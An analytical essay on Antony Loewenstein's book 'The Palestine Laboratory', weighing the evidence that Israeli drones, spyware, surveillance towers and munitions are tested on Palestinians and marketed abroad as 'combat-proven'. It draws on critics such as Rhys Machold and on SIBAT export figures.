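# Antony Loewenstein's "The Palestine Laboratory" and the dispute over "battle-tested" Israeli exports

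## The book, its sources and its argument

*The Palestine Laboratory: How Israel Exports the Technology of Occupation Around the World* (2023) is a book by the Australian journalist Antony Loewenstein about Israel's arms and surveillance industry. Israeli companies sell drones, missiles, sensors and spyware to governments worldwide, and they often describe these goods as "battle-tested", "combat-proven" or "field-proven", meaning that soldiers have used them in military operations. These are sales terms and give no measure of how well a product worked. Loewenstein argues that much of this use took place in the occupied territories of the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and the Gaza Strip, which Israel captured in the 1967 war, and that the Palestinians who live there are unwilling test subjects for the export trade.

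Loewenstein was born in 1974 and grew up in Melbourne in a liberal Jewish home where, he told Strickland (2023) in *In Conversation*, everyone expected him to support Israel. His grandparents had fled Germany and Austria in 1939, and the Nazis murdered most of the family who stayed. When he first visited Israel and the Palestinian territories in 2005, he still called himself a Zionist and believed in a two-state solution, but he has since given up both positions. In *Episode 1* of his later podcast, Loewenstein recalls moving in 2016 to East Jerusalem, where his partner had taken a job with a human rights organisation, and beginning his research for the book there. He stayed until 2020.

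Verso published the book in Britain and the United States in May 2023, and Scribe published it in Australia. It has seven chapters and a conclusion. *Behind the war on Gaza* (Robie, 2024) lists the chapter titles, which run from "Selling weapons to anybody who wants them" and "September 11 was good for business" to "Social media companies don't like Palestinians". The press took little notice of the book until the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed. By early November, Progressive Geographies' *Antony Loewenstein, The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) was directing readers to a free e-book from Verso. Later that month Loewenstein won the Walkley Book Award, one of Australia's main prizes for journalism. A later edition adds a preface, "The Gaza Laboratory". Loewenstein also made a four-part podcast with the American outlet Drop Site News in 2024 and a two-part film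 for Al Jazeera English. According to the synopsis in Films for Action's *The Palestine Laboratory* (2025), the first part of the film is set in the West Bank and Gaza and gives some attention to AI targeting, while the second covers buyers in Greece, Mexico and India and on the US border.

Others had made the argument before Loewenstein. The anthropologist Jeff Halper set it out at length in *War Against the People* (2015). New Frame, a South African news site, traces it to Yotam Feldman's documentary *The Lab* (2013), in which a former Israeli industry minister talks openly about why Israeli weapons sell. The scholar Rhys Machold, a critic of the idea, calls it the laboratory thesis.

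### From checkpoint to arms fair

Loewenstein (2023) explains the mechanism in *Q&A with Antony Loewenstein, author of The Palestine Laboratory*, an interview with his publisher. An army that controls millions of people against their will constantly needs to watch, sort and stop them, which creates demand for cameras, drones, phone interception and fences with sensors. Soldiers use these tools every day and refine them. The army encourages young conscripts to find inventive ways of doing their jobs, and for many units, he says, the job is maintaining the occupation.

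*The Palestine Laboratory and Gaza* (Loewenstein, 2023), an excerpt from the book, describes an app from 2020 that let a commander in the field send a target's details to troops nearby. The colonel in charge of the project compared using it to ordering a pizza by phone.

Many conscripts start companies after they leave the military. Loewenstein gives most weight to veterans of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, and cites a 2016 *Forbes* article that counted more than 1,000 of them as founders of start-ups. The companies take their products to international arms fairs and advertise them as battle-tested. In the starkest example, which comes early in the book, Elbit Systems, Israel's biggest defence company, promoted a drone with footage of air strikes on Palestinian territory, and one of the strikes shown turned out to have killed civilians, including children, according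 to the summary in Leiden University's *Book Review*. Andrew Feinstein, an investigator of the arms trade who examined a film of this kind, told Loewenstein that no other arms-producing country would dare to show such a thing.

The state controls the last step, because an agency of the Defense Ministry, DECA, must license every export. The government therefore chooses who may buy, and Loewenstein thinks it expects something in return, such as a friendly vote at the United Nations. Eli Pinko, a former head of the agency, described the choice in 2021 as "either the civil rights in some country or Israel's right to exist", a remark that The New Republic's *Israel Arms the World's Autocrats* quotes from the book. The ministry also connects exports to diplomacy, though in milder terms. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Packed booths and dozens of international delegations* (2026), a statement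 about a Paris arms fair, officials name advancing Israel's foreign policy as one purpose of defence exports.

This sequence contains four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The *testing claim* is that the army or the companies test or improve products on Palestinians before selling them abroad. The *marketing claim* is that sellers advertise this use to foreign buyers. The *sales claim* is that foreign buyers purchase more because of it. The *motive claim*, the most far-reaching, is that income from exports gives Israel a reason to continue the occupation or to fight wars.

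Loewenstein asserts the first two claims without reservation. On page 18 he writes of "equipment conveniently tested on occupied Palestinians, then marketed as 'battle-tested'", and calls the laboratory "a signature Israeli selling point". He tends to state the sales claim rather than argue for it. He told Verso, for example, that European governments were interested in Israeli missile defences, drones and anti-drone equipment after Russia's invasion of Ukraine because Israel had first developed and tested all of it "in Palestine". This stretches the word "tested" in the case of missile defence. A system that shoots down rockets fired from Gaza has proved effective in that conflict, but nobody tried it out on Palestinians the way the army tries out a checkpoint camera.

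It is harder to settle how far Loewenstein asserts the motive claim, and his readers disagree about it. Several sentences in the excerpt lean that way, describing the dehumanisation that comes with endless occupation as "an export asset", the homeland security industry as having "monetized" its tools and strategy, and Israelis as paying "no political or financial price" for maintaining the system. One chapter is titled "Preventing an outbreak of peace". But when Loewenstein explains why the occupation exists and persists, he turns to ideology. He borrows "politicide" from the Israeli sociologist Baruch Kimmerling, who meant by it the dissolution of the Palestinians as a political and social people, and he describes a wish for separation that most Israeli Jews now share. He cites money to explain why Israel *sells* weapons. He told Strickland that it does so for income and influence, and to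 gather like-minded states around itself.

In these passages, Loewenstein asserts that the occupation is profitable and that nothing makes Israel stop, which is weaker than saying that Israel occupies for the profit. He also argues that the exports protect the occupation, whatever first caused it. Robie reports his view that Israel hoped to "insulate itself" from a political backlash against the occupation by selling so widely.

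Some sympathetic reviewers have read him as going further. Curthoys (2024), in *Israel as the Abyss*, finds in the book an Israel "increasingly commercially invested in the perpetual domination of the Palestinians", and the Leiden reviewer concludes that repression is a "boon" to the state rather than a cost. By contrast, Meghar (2025), in *Book Review — The Palestine Laboratory*, believes that arms companies have structural incentives to prolong conflict but faults Loewenstein for lacking a framework to explain them. As a Marxist student of the arms industry, she would probably have noticed if the book had worked out the claim about motive.

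### Three cases

Loewenstein's cases differ a good deal in how well they support the testing claim. The best known is also, on that point, the weakest.

Pegasus is spyware that NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells to governments. Once it is on a phone, an operator can read messages, listen to calls, track the owner's location and switch on the microphone. Newer versions can be installed without the victim clicking on anything. NSO was founded in 2010. According to The Electronic Intifada (2023), one of its founders, Niv Karmi, had recently retired from the military, where he specialised in intelligence. Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017 with the approval of the Israeli authorities. Loewenstein also names Mexico as a customer, and his account of such cases relies partly on victims he spent years getting to know. In These Times' *How Israeli Spyware Endangers Activists Across the Globe* describes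 one such case, that of Griselda Triana, the widow of the Mexican journalist Javier Valdez. Ten days after his murder in 2017, she began to receive strange text messages, and almost a year later she learned that someone had tried to get into her phone with Pegasus.

There is good evidence that someone used Pegasus on Palestinians too. In November 2021 Front Line Defenders, a Dublin organisation that supports human rights workers, reported finding the spyware on the phones of six staff members of Palestinian human rights groups. Israel's defence ministry designated these groups as terrorist organisations. Jacobin's *Israel Is Hacking the Phones of Palestinian NGOs* (2021) attributes the hacking to Israel, which is a reasonable inference, but finding the software does not prove it.

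Journalists first reported the use of Pegasus in 2016, Saudi Arabia bought it in 2017, and the Palestinian cases surfaced only in 2021. Those cases establish that Palestinians were among the targets, but not that NSO or the army tried the product on Palestinians before selling it. That may have happened, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to disclose it, but for now it is an inference from the founders' careers and from what is known of Unit 8200. Loewenstein's argument that NSO is private "only in name" is better supported, since the government had to approve each sale and could use it to win friends.

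The order of events fits Loewenstein's argument in the case of drones. Human Rights Watch investigated Israel's 2008–09 offensive in Gaza and concluded that missiles from drones had killed dozens of civilians. It identified the Heron, made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), as one of the main drones in the operation. About a decade later, IAI was offering the Heron to Frontex, the European Union's border agency, and its website described the drone as "combat-proven". Transnational Institute interprets that phrase as code for Gaza in *Will Europe use Israeli drones against refugees?* In 2020 Frontex signed two contracts worth €50 million each for flights over the Mediterranean, one with Airbus and IAI for the Heron and the other with Elbit, according to Statewatch's *Border surveillance, drones and militarisation of the Mediterranean*. IAI and Airbus announced a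 follow-on contract in December 2024, according to The Electronic Intifada (2025).

Frontex uses unarmed drones to look for boats. Drawing on Sea-Watch, a charity that runs rescue ships, Loewenstein accuses European officials of seeing people in distress and then letting them drown or helping to send them back to Libya. The Irish Times' *Israeli drones an essential part of EU's attempt to stop refugees* (2024) found a Heron drone on patrol on five of the seven days in a week when one rescue crew was at sea.

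Sources independent of Loewenstein therefore document both the use on Palestinians and the advertising. It is still an inference that Frontex chose the Heron *because* of Gaza. Loewenstein told Strickland that European officials find the record "very appealing", but he quoted none of them. Before it signed, Frontex also paid IAI $5.5 million for up to 600 hours of trial flights. These trials gave it a second source of information about whether the drone worked, and perhaps a better one for its purposes, because searching for boats at sea is a different task from bombing a city.

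In 2014 US Customs and Border Protection gave Elbit's American subsidiary a $145 million contract for fixed surveillance towers along the Mexican border in southern Arizona. *Interview with Gabriel M. Schivone* (2018) mentions an earlier Elbit subcontract on the border, from 2006, also for a "virtual wall". Stop the Wall, a Palestinian campaign, describes a further $26 million contract for ten towers on the reservation of the Tohono O'odham, a Native American nation. One of these is 160 feet high and uses night-vision cameras, thermal sensors and radar to follow every person and vehicle up to 7.5 miles away. The system keeps an archive, so an agent can retrace someone's movements. The towers work partly by being visible. A Border Patrol agent told activists in 2015 that people who see the towers go around them, and that the patrol then knows where to wait.

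The evidence for a West Bank origin is a line in Elbit's promotional video, "10+ years securing the world's most challenging border". CounterPunch's *At the Palestine-Mexico Border* (2023) cites it and says that the Arizona towers are the same ones that first stood in the West Bank. Loewenstein is more careful, and speaks of "similar kinds" of technology in the West Bank and on the barrier around Gaza. The video is fair evidence for the marketing claim, since Elbit was plainly using its experience at home to sell to an American customer. But neither the slogan nor the resemblance shows whether Elbit developed this particular tower by watching Palestinians. Loewenstein also says that the US wanted Elbit's technology because of that experience, but, as with Frontex, he cites no official who says so.

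### Selling after the Gaza war

The marketing claim has become easier to document since the book came out, largely because sellers now make it more explicitly. Drop Site News obtained a recording of DefenseTech Week, a December 2025 conference at Tel Aviv University, and reported on it in *This Has Redefined Israel's Global Identity*. Amir Baram, the director general of the Defense Ministry, told the audience that Israel's products were "combat proven systems", not just "lab projects". An Elbit vice-president also used the phrase "combat proven". Boaz Levy, the head of IAI, said that two years of war had made most of the company's products "valid for the rest of the world", and that the lessons of the war would affect future business.

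Defense Tech Expo Israel 2026, held two months later, was the largest such exhibition in the country since October 2023. In an English-language advertisement, the organisers promised "combat-proven technologies that shaped the recent conflict". The wording comes from an opponent, Sluzker Amran (2026), a human rights lawyer who calls the war a genocide and went to the exhibition to disrupt it. In *When Israeli arms merchants boast of Gaza serving as a lab*, she reads the advertisement as an admission that Gaza is a laboratory. But her account also gives some reason to doubt that buyers were eager. Most of the people in the hall were Israelis, and she cites reports that the large foreign procurement delegations of earlier years had thinned out. At the December conference, an executive of the missile maker Rafael also said that Israel was experiencing a boycott and that the industry had to take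 it into account.

Levy also listed Gaza, Iran and Yemen as places where IAI's products had been used in combat. When Loewenstein was writing, he could tell Strickland that "battle tested" means used in Palestine or on Palestinians. But after two years of missile exchanges with Iran and with the Houthis in Yemen, a buyer of air defences who hears the phrase may think of those exchanges instead.

### What the book rests on

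The thirteen endnotes in the December 2023 excerpt give some idea of how Loewenstein works. Ten cite newspapers, websites or broadcasters, and four of these cite the Israeli daily *Haaretz*. Two more cite Kimmerling and one cites an Israeli think tank. Even the archival material is secondhand. A land official's hope in 1965 for an eventual "transfer" of the Arabs is in the Israel State Archives, but Loewenstein takes it from a *Haaretz* article. One excerpt is a small sample, but it is consistent with what he told Verso, that he wanted to bring foreign readers much that had stayed in the Hebrew press.

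Loewenstein also uses declassified documents on Israel's dealings with Pinochet's Chile and apartheid South Africa, and an interview with Daniel Silberman, an activist who has pressed Israel to disclose what it did in Chile. This is strong evidence that Israel has long been willing to arm repressive governments. It has little bearing on whether anyone tested the goods on Palestinians, and most of the surveillance products in the later chapters did not exist at the time. The best evidence for the marketing claim is the sales material itself, including brochures that Loewenstein says companies kept secret. The testing claim requires identifying and dating the use of particular products, which investigators from human rights organisations can do for a drone in a strike or spyware on a phone.

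Interviews with Palestinians provide a different kind of evidence. In the podcast, Mariam Dawwas, a journalist who escaped from Gaza, describes bombing unlike any she had heard before and says she knew the army was using a new weapon. She identified it as the F-35 fighter, and Loewenstein confirms that Israel has flown F-35s over Gaza. Her account of the experience is hard to doubt, but the F-35 is an American aircraft, so it is not an example of an Israeli product bound for export. People under bombardment also cannot tell whether a weapon is being tested or used routinely.

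The sales claim needs evidence from the buyer's side, such as a tender's scoring or a procurement officer's explanation of why the Israeli bid won. None of the three cases above includes such evidence.

Supportive reviewers have mostly praised how much evidence the book gathers. The scientist and writer Brian Martin, in bmartin.cc's *What should we think about the Israeli government and companies selling weapons* (2023), admired its "comprehensive referencing". Meghar found that it lacked theory but had a "strong empirical foundation". Shir Hever, an economist who has written on the privatisation of Israeli security, gave the most specific endorsement on Penguin Random House's page for the book, singling out the voices of researchers and of the people affected. Mairav Zonszein of the International Crisis Group was otherwise persuaded but wanted to hear more from the people affected.

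The New Arab's review, *The Palestine Laboratory*, calls the links between the occupation and the industry's success "easily traceable". It argues that "battle-tested" is a misnomer because Israel has fought no battle against another army since 1973. In fact, Israel fought Syrian forces in Lebanon in 1982. The least enthusiastic of the favourable reviews, also titled *The Palestine Laboratory*, is by Challen, a former British member of parliament. He accepts the book's accusations but points out that most of the evidence was already public, and credits Loewenstein with collecting it in one readable place. He adds that Halper's 2015 book "goes into much more detail", except perhaps on cyber warfare.

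## Objections from defenders of the industry and from critics of the occupation

All of these reviewers accept Loewenstein's main accusations. Defenders of Israel seem to have largely ignored the book. Media monitors such as CAMERA and HonestReporting, and journals such as *Fathom* and *Israel Affairs*, do not appear to have reviewed it at length. The case for the industry therefore comes from officials, retired officers and analysts whom reporters asked about Israeli arms sales in general. The most sustained criticism of the book comes from Rhys Machold, who opposes the occupation as firmly as Loewenstein does.

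### The defenders' case

Israel's Defense Ministry denies treating battlefields as places to test weapons and says its equipment is there to protect Israel and its population, according to Arab News' *Demand soars for Israel's battle-tested weapons tech despite global criticism* (2026). The denial is mainly about purpose. On this view, an army at war brings new equipment into service when it needs it, and the war does not become an experiment because soldiers learn from using that equipment, as soldiers do everywhere. "Combat-proven" is then a true description, and the ministry can use it without contradicting itself. A week before the denial appeared in print, the ministry was promoting "Combat-Proven Technologies" at a gathering in Helsinki.

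*The Cruel Experiments of Israel's Arms Industry* (2016), which came out seven years before Loewenstein's book, quotes two veterans of the defence establishment who defend the industry's advertising. Shlomo Brom, a retired brigadier general, was asked whether companies win foreign business by saying that they have tested their products on Palestinians. "Of course," he said. "Why not?" Uzi Rubin, a founder of the Arrow missile defence programme, called the advertising legitimate and pointed out that the Vietnam War had sold a lot of weapons too. Both men concede that companies advertise this way and dispute only that it is shameful. Rubin also comes close to conceding that using the weapons on Palestinians helps to sell them, since he thinks that war usually sells weapons.

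The security analyst Zoran Kusovac conceded even more when he spoke to Dowling in *Dirty secret of Israel's weapons exports*, an Al Jazeera feature from November 2023. He said that a laboratory has its limits and that Israel "is testing in the field", with so little time between rounds of fighting that companies can develop products almost in real time. He meant this as a reason to buy Israeli weapons, but it contradicts the ministry's denial.

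Defenders of the industry can reasonably argue that a government has every reason to ask how a weapon performed in use before trusting its soldiers' lives to it, and that a seller does nothing wrong by answering truthfully. But accurate marketing does not address Loewenstein's objection that many of the people these weapons are used on live under military rule and never agreed to any of it.

Seth Frantzman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, has covered the Israeli arms industry for a decade. He told the reporters who received the ministry's denial that conflicts have multiplied, that most countries have no time to develop their own systems, and that they turn to Israel because they can see its systems working. This supports the sales claim, but it explains the sales mainly by buyers' fear and treats the occupation as incidental. One company in the same article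 fits his account fairly well. Massivit made 3D printers for film sets until defence officials approached it in 2025 about drone parts. Its chief executive says that inquiries have risen by 200 per cent since Israel and the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. The company had no history of policing Palestinians to use as a selling point, though the inquiries may not lead to orders.

Arab News quoted Omar Shakir of DAWN, a human rights group, for the opposing view, and did not include a response from Loewenstein. Shakir said that companies had been able to "parlay the use of their products in Gaza" into more business.

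Lawrence Freedman, an emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, told Dowling that "nobody fights wars just to show off their weapons." Rubin had said much the same in 2016. This is a convincing reply to the claim that Israel fights wars only to market its weapons, because those wars have had other and more obvious causes, above all the Hamas attack of October 2023. But because Freedman said "just", his remark is compatible with a weaker claim, that export income makes the occupation easier to maintain. Jeff Halper made that weaker claim to the 2016 reporters. He said flatly that Israel had kept the occupation because it is a laboratory, but then described a split between a right wing that wants the land and "the military and the economic people", who see a resource they should not give up. Freedman's remark does not answer a claim about what one faction wants, though Halper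 named nobody in that faction.

Dowling follows Freedman's remark with two points Loewenstein often makes, that Israel markets what it has used in Gaza and that the exports are "an insurance policy" against pressure to end the occupation. Neither point contradicts Freedman, since both can be true even if nobody started a war for money.

Dowling also offers some evidence for the sales claim. At least ten countries ordered variants of the Heron drone between 2008 and 2011, which he presents as a surge after the Gaza offensive of 2008–09. That offensive began only in the last week of 2008, so some of the orders may have come before it.

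### One mortar bomb and four meanings of "tested"

Part of the disagreement is over the word "tested", which can mean a trial before an army adopts a weapon, its first use in combat, improvement in the light of combat, or a demonstration for buyers. Elbit's Iron Sting, a 120-millimetre mortar bomb guided by laser or GPS, has been tested in all four senses. An ordinary mortar bomb may land two or three hundred feet from its target, whereas the Iron Sting is supposed to hit a particular room.

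The trial before adoption was ordinary. In March 2021 Elbit Systems (2021) announced, with the ministry and the army, that the bomb had completed its final trials at a site in southern Israel and could go into serial production. Elbit began advertising it that month, so the first advertisements were based on test-range trials, not on use in Gaza.

Accounts of Iron Sting's first combat use conflict. On 14 October 2023 the IDF, Israel's army, released a video and said that commandos had used the weapon "for the first time" the night before. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, gives the date as 22 October. But a month after its first announcement, the IDF said it had already used Iron Sting in its May 2021 operation in Gaza and had only now made it operational. Globes' *Smart mortar gives IDF advantage in urban warfare* reported that the bomb was "not a new weapon" and that the novelty in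 2023 was showing it in public.

*Iron Sting's Precision Counters Tunnel-Shafts*, a promotional article that the manufacturer, Elbit Systems, published during the war, describes the 2021 deployment as "a pre-operational test". If that is accurate, the army tried out the weapon in Gaza before it formally entered service, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's denial. The ministry could reply that the crews had military targets and would have fired at them anyway. Elbit does not say what the crews hit, how often they fired or what anyone measured, and a copywriter may have chosen the phrase loosely. Even so, this is better evidence for the testing claim than anything known about Pegasus.

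The bomb fits Loewenstein's account only in part. The army says that in 2023 it aimed the bomb at Hamas posts and rocket launchers. The phrase "unwilling test subject" describes a Palestinian civilian whose face a camera scans at a checkpoint much better than it describes a Palestinian fighter at a launcher.

Arms companies' use of combat experience to improve their weapons is well documented. An Elbit vice-president, identified only as L., says in Ynetnews' *'The Iron Sting turns statistical chance into a precise hit'* that commanders in Gaza who have trouble with a mortar telephone her directly. A colleague calls the army's feedback "immediate". Petrov's *Elbit to develop extended-range Iron Sting, showcases Sling mortar system*, which covers a trade conference in Britain in January 2025, reports that the company was developing the Iron Sting mortar bomb further in response to feedback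 from the war. It wanted to extend the range from 12 to 15 kilometres and add a warhead for use against armoured vehicles.

But any army at war uses what it learns in combat to improve its equipment, including defensive equipment. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* describes changes to Israel's rocket interceptor that also draw on lessons from the war. The sponge bullet, which police and soldiers fire at crowds, is closer to what Loewenstein has in mind. The human rights lawyer Eitay Mack told the 2016 reporters that Israeli forces in East Jerusalem found the blue version too weak against Palestinians in thick clothing and switched to a harder black one, which has caused dozens of people to lose an eye or another organ. The black bullet's manufacturer is in Pennsylvania, so this feedback from use on Palestinians was about an American product.

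The army released its video and gave Breaking Defense a close look at Iron Sting with L., an officer who had helped develop it. L. agreed that the whole world would soon want to buy the weapon, and called this "one of our main goals". Elbit Systems wrote that customers around the globe were "keenly observing" how the bomb performed. In July 2024 the company announced a contract worth about $190 million with Israel's Defense Ministry and cited the weapon's "combat experience" (Elbit Systems, 2024). The ministry put the order's value at more than $220 million, for thousands of rounds (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2024). Iron Sting therefore strongly supports the marketing claim but so far offers little support for the sales claim, since Elbit's announcement mentions worldwide demand without naming a foreign buyer.

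### A sympathetic reviewer's doubts

Zonszein (2023) gave the book one of its few mixed reviews, *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians*, in the magazine of the London think tank Chatham House. She found Loewenstein's argument that Israel profits from surveilling Palestinians persuasive. She thought his history of Israeli arms deals, from Pinochet's Chile to South Sudan, was impressively brief but at times simplistic.

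Her complaint about sources is more specific. Loewenstein writes that many Palestinians do not know that private firms now do much of the occupation's work, because it makes no difference to them who harasses them at a checkpoint. He supports this with one Palestinian source, which is weak evidence for a claim about what several million people know, and an odd choice in a book about what is done to them.

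Zonszein also doubted that Loewenstein had shown what makes Israel distinctive. He calls its foreign policy "amoral and opportunistic", a description she thought fit many other countries. Governments need not be autocratic to want spyware, and Loewenstein himself writes that the demand would survive the end of NSO. She would have preferred more on surveillance worldwide and less debunking of an Israeli myth.

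### Machold: the laboratory as an advertisement

Machold, who teaches international relations at the University of Glasgow, argues in *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (*Political Geography*, 2018) that critics who call Palestine a laboratory reinforce misleading ideas at the core of what he calls Israel's settler colonial project, though he credits the thesis with "powerful insights". The word "laboratory" suggests expertise, control and results, which an Israeli arms company would like its customers to believe in.

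Machold's book *Fabricating Homeland Security* (2024) examines how Israeli security expertise was sold to India. After gunmen killed more than 170 people in Mumbai in November 2008, Israel sent intelligence officers and paramedics and was very critical of India, and many Indian officials concluded that they needed Israeli expertise. A delegation from the state of Maharashtra toured Israel in July 2009. Machold interviewed officials, police officers, business people and arms dealers in both countries, and in 2012 he attended a London security conference with 250 vendors. Vanaik (2024), in *Fabricating Homeland Security in India*, explains that the title has three senses: building a kind of state, making up an ideology to justify it, and weaving the parts together. Machold argues that Israeli firms and officials create a partly false belief in their expertise.

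He found that the results in Mumbai were modest. The state set up a commando force and bought new weapons, but it added them to the old police force, which remained under the control of politicians and bureaucrats. Officials said that India was too large and too varied to copy Israel. This bears on the sales claim because Israel's reputation clearly impressed people but changed less than the sellers had hoped.

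Vanaik wonders whether the finding still holds, because the research mostly stops in 2014, before Narendra Modi came to power, and Indian purchases of Israeli weapons and surveillance equipment have risen sharply since. Machold accepts this, but sees no comparable advance in training or regular consultation. Hever, who reviewed the book for the website Jadaliyya, reads it differently, as showing that Mumbai adopted Israeli methods of mass surveillance and profiling. Vanaik's account is probably more reliable, because it gives more detail about what the state government did and Hever misdates the attacks to 2011.

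Machold updated the argument in *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (Jewish Currents, October 2025). He believes that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, and that talk of a high-tech laboratory misdescribes its methods, because demolition, sniper fire, disease and starvation need no advanced technology. When Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in Beirut in 2024, it used unguided American bombs. The Merkava tank, a symbol of Israeli engineering, has an American engine and transmission, and the military has relied on Microsoft for cloud storage. American forces have shot down many of the missiles that Iran and the Houthis fired at Israel. Machold puts total American aid since 1948 at $174 billion. He thinks Israel stands out for its political success in securing this support, along with American vetoes at the United Nations.

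He argues that stories of self-reliance helped Israel secure American support. Israel won the 1967 war largely with French aircraft, credited the victory to its own ingenuity, and persuaded Washington that it was an asset worth paying for. Aid rose from $360 million in 1968 to about $2.2 billion in 1973. He concludes that if Israel depends on Western suppliers, its opponents should put their effort into cutting off the supplies.

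The aid figures are weaker support than they look. In Phenomenal World's *From Domination to Extermination* (2025), Hever writes that Israel began to depend on American military finance in the middle of the 1973 war, when Syria and Egypt were advancing and Israel needed rescuing. Much of the jump to $2.2 billion may therefore have been emergency aid.

### Hever's response

Hever praises Machold's interviews with Israeli security companies and takes seriously Machold's preference for the metaphor of a "factory" over a laboratory. But he thinks the book gives a secondary role to the people these systems police, and Zonszein made a similar criticism of Loewenstein's book. Hever also thinks events have made Machold's book outdated. Both Machold and Loewenstein describe an industry built for managing a population, but Hever argues that since October 2023 Israel has turned to what he calls extermination,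 and the marketable "smart" methods matter less.

In a later article, however, Hever still uses the word "laboratory", but for a particular period. The model developed mainly during the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, when it gave Israeli military technology "a scientific aura". The products were real and suited to surveillance, riot control and imprisonment, but they were much less useful in a conventional war. Israel has therefore fought since 2023 mainly with imported weapons, while Elbit's growth has come from domestic orders. On this account, the laboratory description was once accurate but is now out of date. Israeli executives were still promoting "combat proven" systems in December 2025, evidently because they thought the idea retained some appeal.

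### Refutation or change of emphasis

Machold and Loewenstein debated the matter on Jewish Currents' podcast *Debating the "Palestine Laboratory"* (December 2025) and agreed about most of it. Machold did not deny the testing claim. He called Pegasus "absolutely devastating" and had no doubt that technology companies were learning from data gathered in Gaza. He also needs the marketing claim to be true, because his whole objection is that critics repeat what the sellers say.

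Loewenstein conceded that there is a danger of doing Israel's publicity for it. He also said that the laboratory had never been only about sophisticated equipment, and that Israel is partly selling "the concept of getting away with it". He had told Dowling the same thing two years earlier, so this was not a retreat under pressure. It brings him very close to Machold's view that the real innovation is political, but it also stretches his thesis well beyond testing. Foreign governments may well admire Israel's impunity, but that would be true even if no Israeli company had ever tested anything on anyone.

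Israel's dependence on the West is stronger evidence against the motive claim. Machold and Loewenstein agreed that Washington could change the course of the war with a telephone call. If so, export income probably isn't what keeps the war going. Machold thinks Israel would collapse almost immediately without Western support. Loewenstein disagrees, pointing to Israel's ties with India and its admirers on the far right in many countries.

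Machold's best challenge is to the sales claim. Germany, Italy and Spain export arms on a scale similar to Israel's, and none has fought a major war in a long time. "Where are their laboratories?" he asked. He suggested that Israel's real advantage is its willingness to sell to almost anyone. His example was the Arava, an aircraft so poor that the Israeli military would not buy it, so it went to Central America instead. Loewenstein answered that the United States had its own laboratories in Iraq and Afghanistan, that Ukraine had become another, and that not every exporter needs one. He added that Pegasus sold so well because governments had used it against dissidents and journalists around the world, a reason that has little to do with Palestinians.

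The comparison with Italy and Spain shows that a country can sell many weapons without proving them in war, but it does not rule out that war helps sales. Testing that would require knowing whether Israeli sales rise after fighting, which products account for the rise, and whether other countries' sales rise at the same time.

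## What the export figures show

The Defense Ministry publishes some of the figures needed for such a test. SIBAT, the ministry's directorate that promotes defence exports, collects contract values from the companies and announces a total each year. *Israel Defense Exports Update*, a set of SIBAT slides, gives the totals since 2015.

| Year | Signed contracts ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
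|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.8 | |
| 2016 | 6.6 | +14% |
| 2017 | 9.4 | +43% |
| 2018 | 7.6 | −19% |
| 2019 | 7.3 | −4% |
| 2020 | 8.6 | +17% |
| 2021 | 11.4 | +34% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | +10% |
| 2023 | 13.1 | +4% |
| 2024 | 14.8 | +13% |
| 2025 | 19.2 | +30% |

The export figures cover contracts that companies report signing, not weapons delivered. An order that takes years to fill counts in full in the year it is signed, so one large deal can produce a record year. Both the slides and the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026) say exports quadrupled over the decade. By the ministry's own numbers, they grew by a factor of about 3.3, and some of that growth is inflation.

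The jumps in exports follow the wars in Gaza only loosely, which weakens the claim that fighting there sells weapons directly. The steepest jump, in 2017, came three years after the 2014 Gaza war. The 2021 jump coincided with an eleven-day war in May, but also with the first full year of the Abraham Accords, under which the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco established relations with Israel. According to The New Arab, contracts with Arab countries were worth $1 billion in 2021. A year later the Accords countries alone signed contracts worth about $3 billion, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023). That increase was larger than the total growth in Israeli defense exports in 2022, so sales to all other countries combined fell.

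Exports have grown quickly since the war began in October 2023, as would be expected if use in combat helped sales. But they had also set records in 2021 and 2022, before the war.

### Drones, cameras and spyware

The ministry reports each product group's share of total exports as a percentage. The table below converts these percentages to dollars for three years, using the two releases already named and the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025). The ministry rounds its percentages, so the smallest dollar amounts are rough.

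| Product group ($ billion) | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 2.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Observation and optronics | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Radar and electronic warfare | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Drones | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Intelligence, information and cyber | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Drones are the fairest test of the sales claim, because investigators have documented their use on Palestinians better than that of any other major Israeli export. They made up a quarter of all contracts in 2022 but only 1 per cent in 2024, the first full calendar year of a war in which the army flew drones over Gaza continually. Sales recovered somewhat in 2025, to about a quarter of the 2022 figure. A few very large orders may have inflated 2022, and buyers impressed by the drones' performance in 2024 may not sign until 2027. Still, foreign governments did not rush to buy drones that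 had just been used in combat over Gaza.

Spyware and related products have declined too, from 6 per cent of the total in 2022 to 2 per cent in 2025. Pegasus is prominent in the argument about Israeli exports, but these figures suggest it brings in very little of the money. They may miss some sales, because they cover only what companies report to SIBAT, and a firm that Israeli veterans run from Cyprus or Greece would presumably have no reason to report. Spyware's political value could also be far greater than its price, which is roughly what Loewenstein argues about NSO.

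Drones and cyber products together came to about $1.2 billion in 2025, or 6 per cent of exports. That share may understate sales of the tools most directly involved in controlling an occupied population, because it leaves out observation and optronics, a group that covers cameras, thermal imagers and sights. Sales in that group rose by $3.3 billion in one year, about three quarters of the growth in all Israeli exports in 2025. Elbit's surveillance towers in the Arizona desert use equipment of this sort, but so do tanks, ships and aircraft, and the ministry has not said what was sold or to whom. Contracts worth more than $100 million made up 53 per cent of the year's total, so one or two of them could account for the whole increase.

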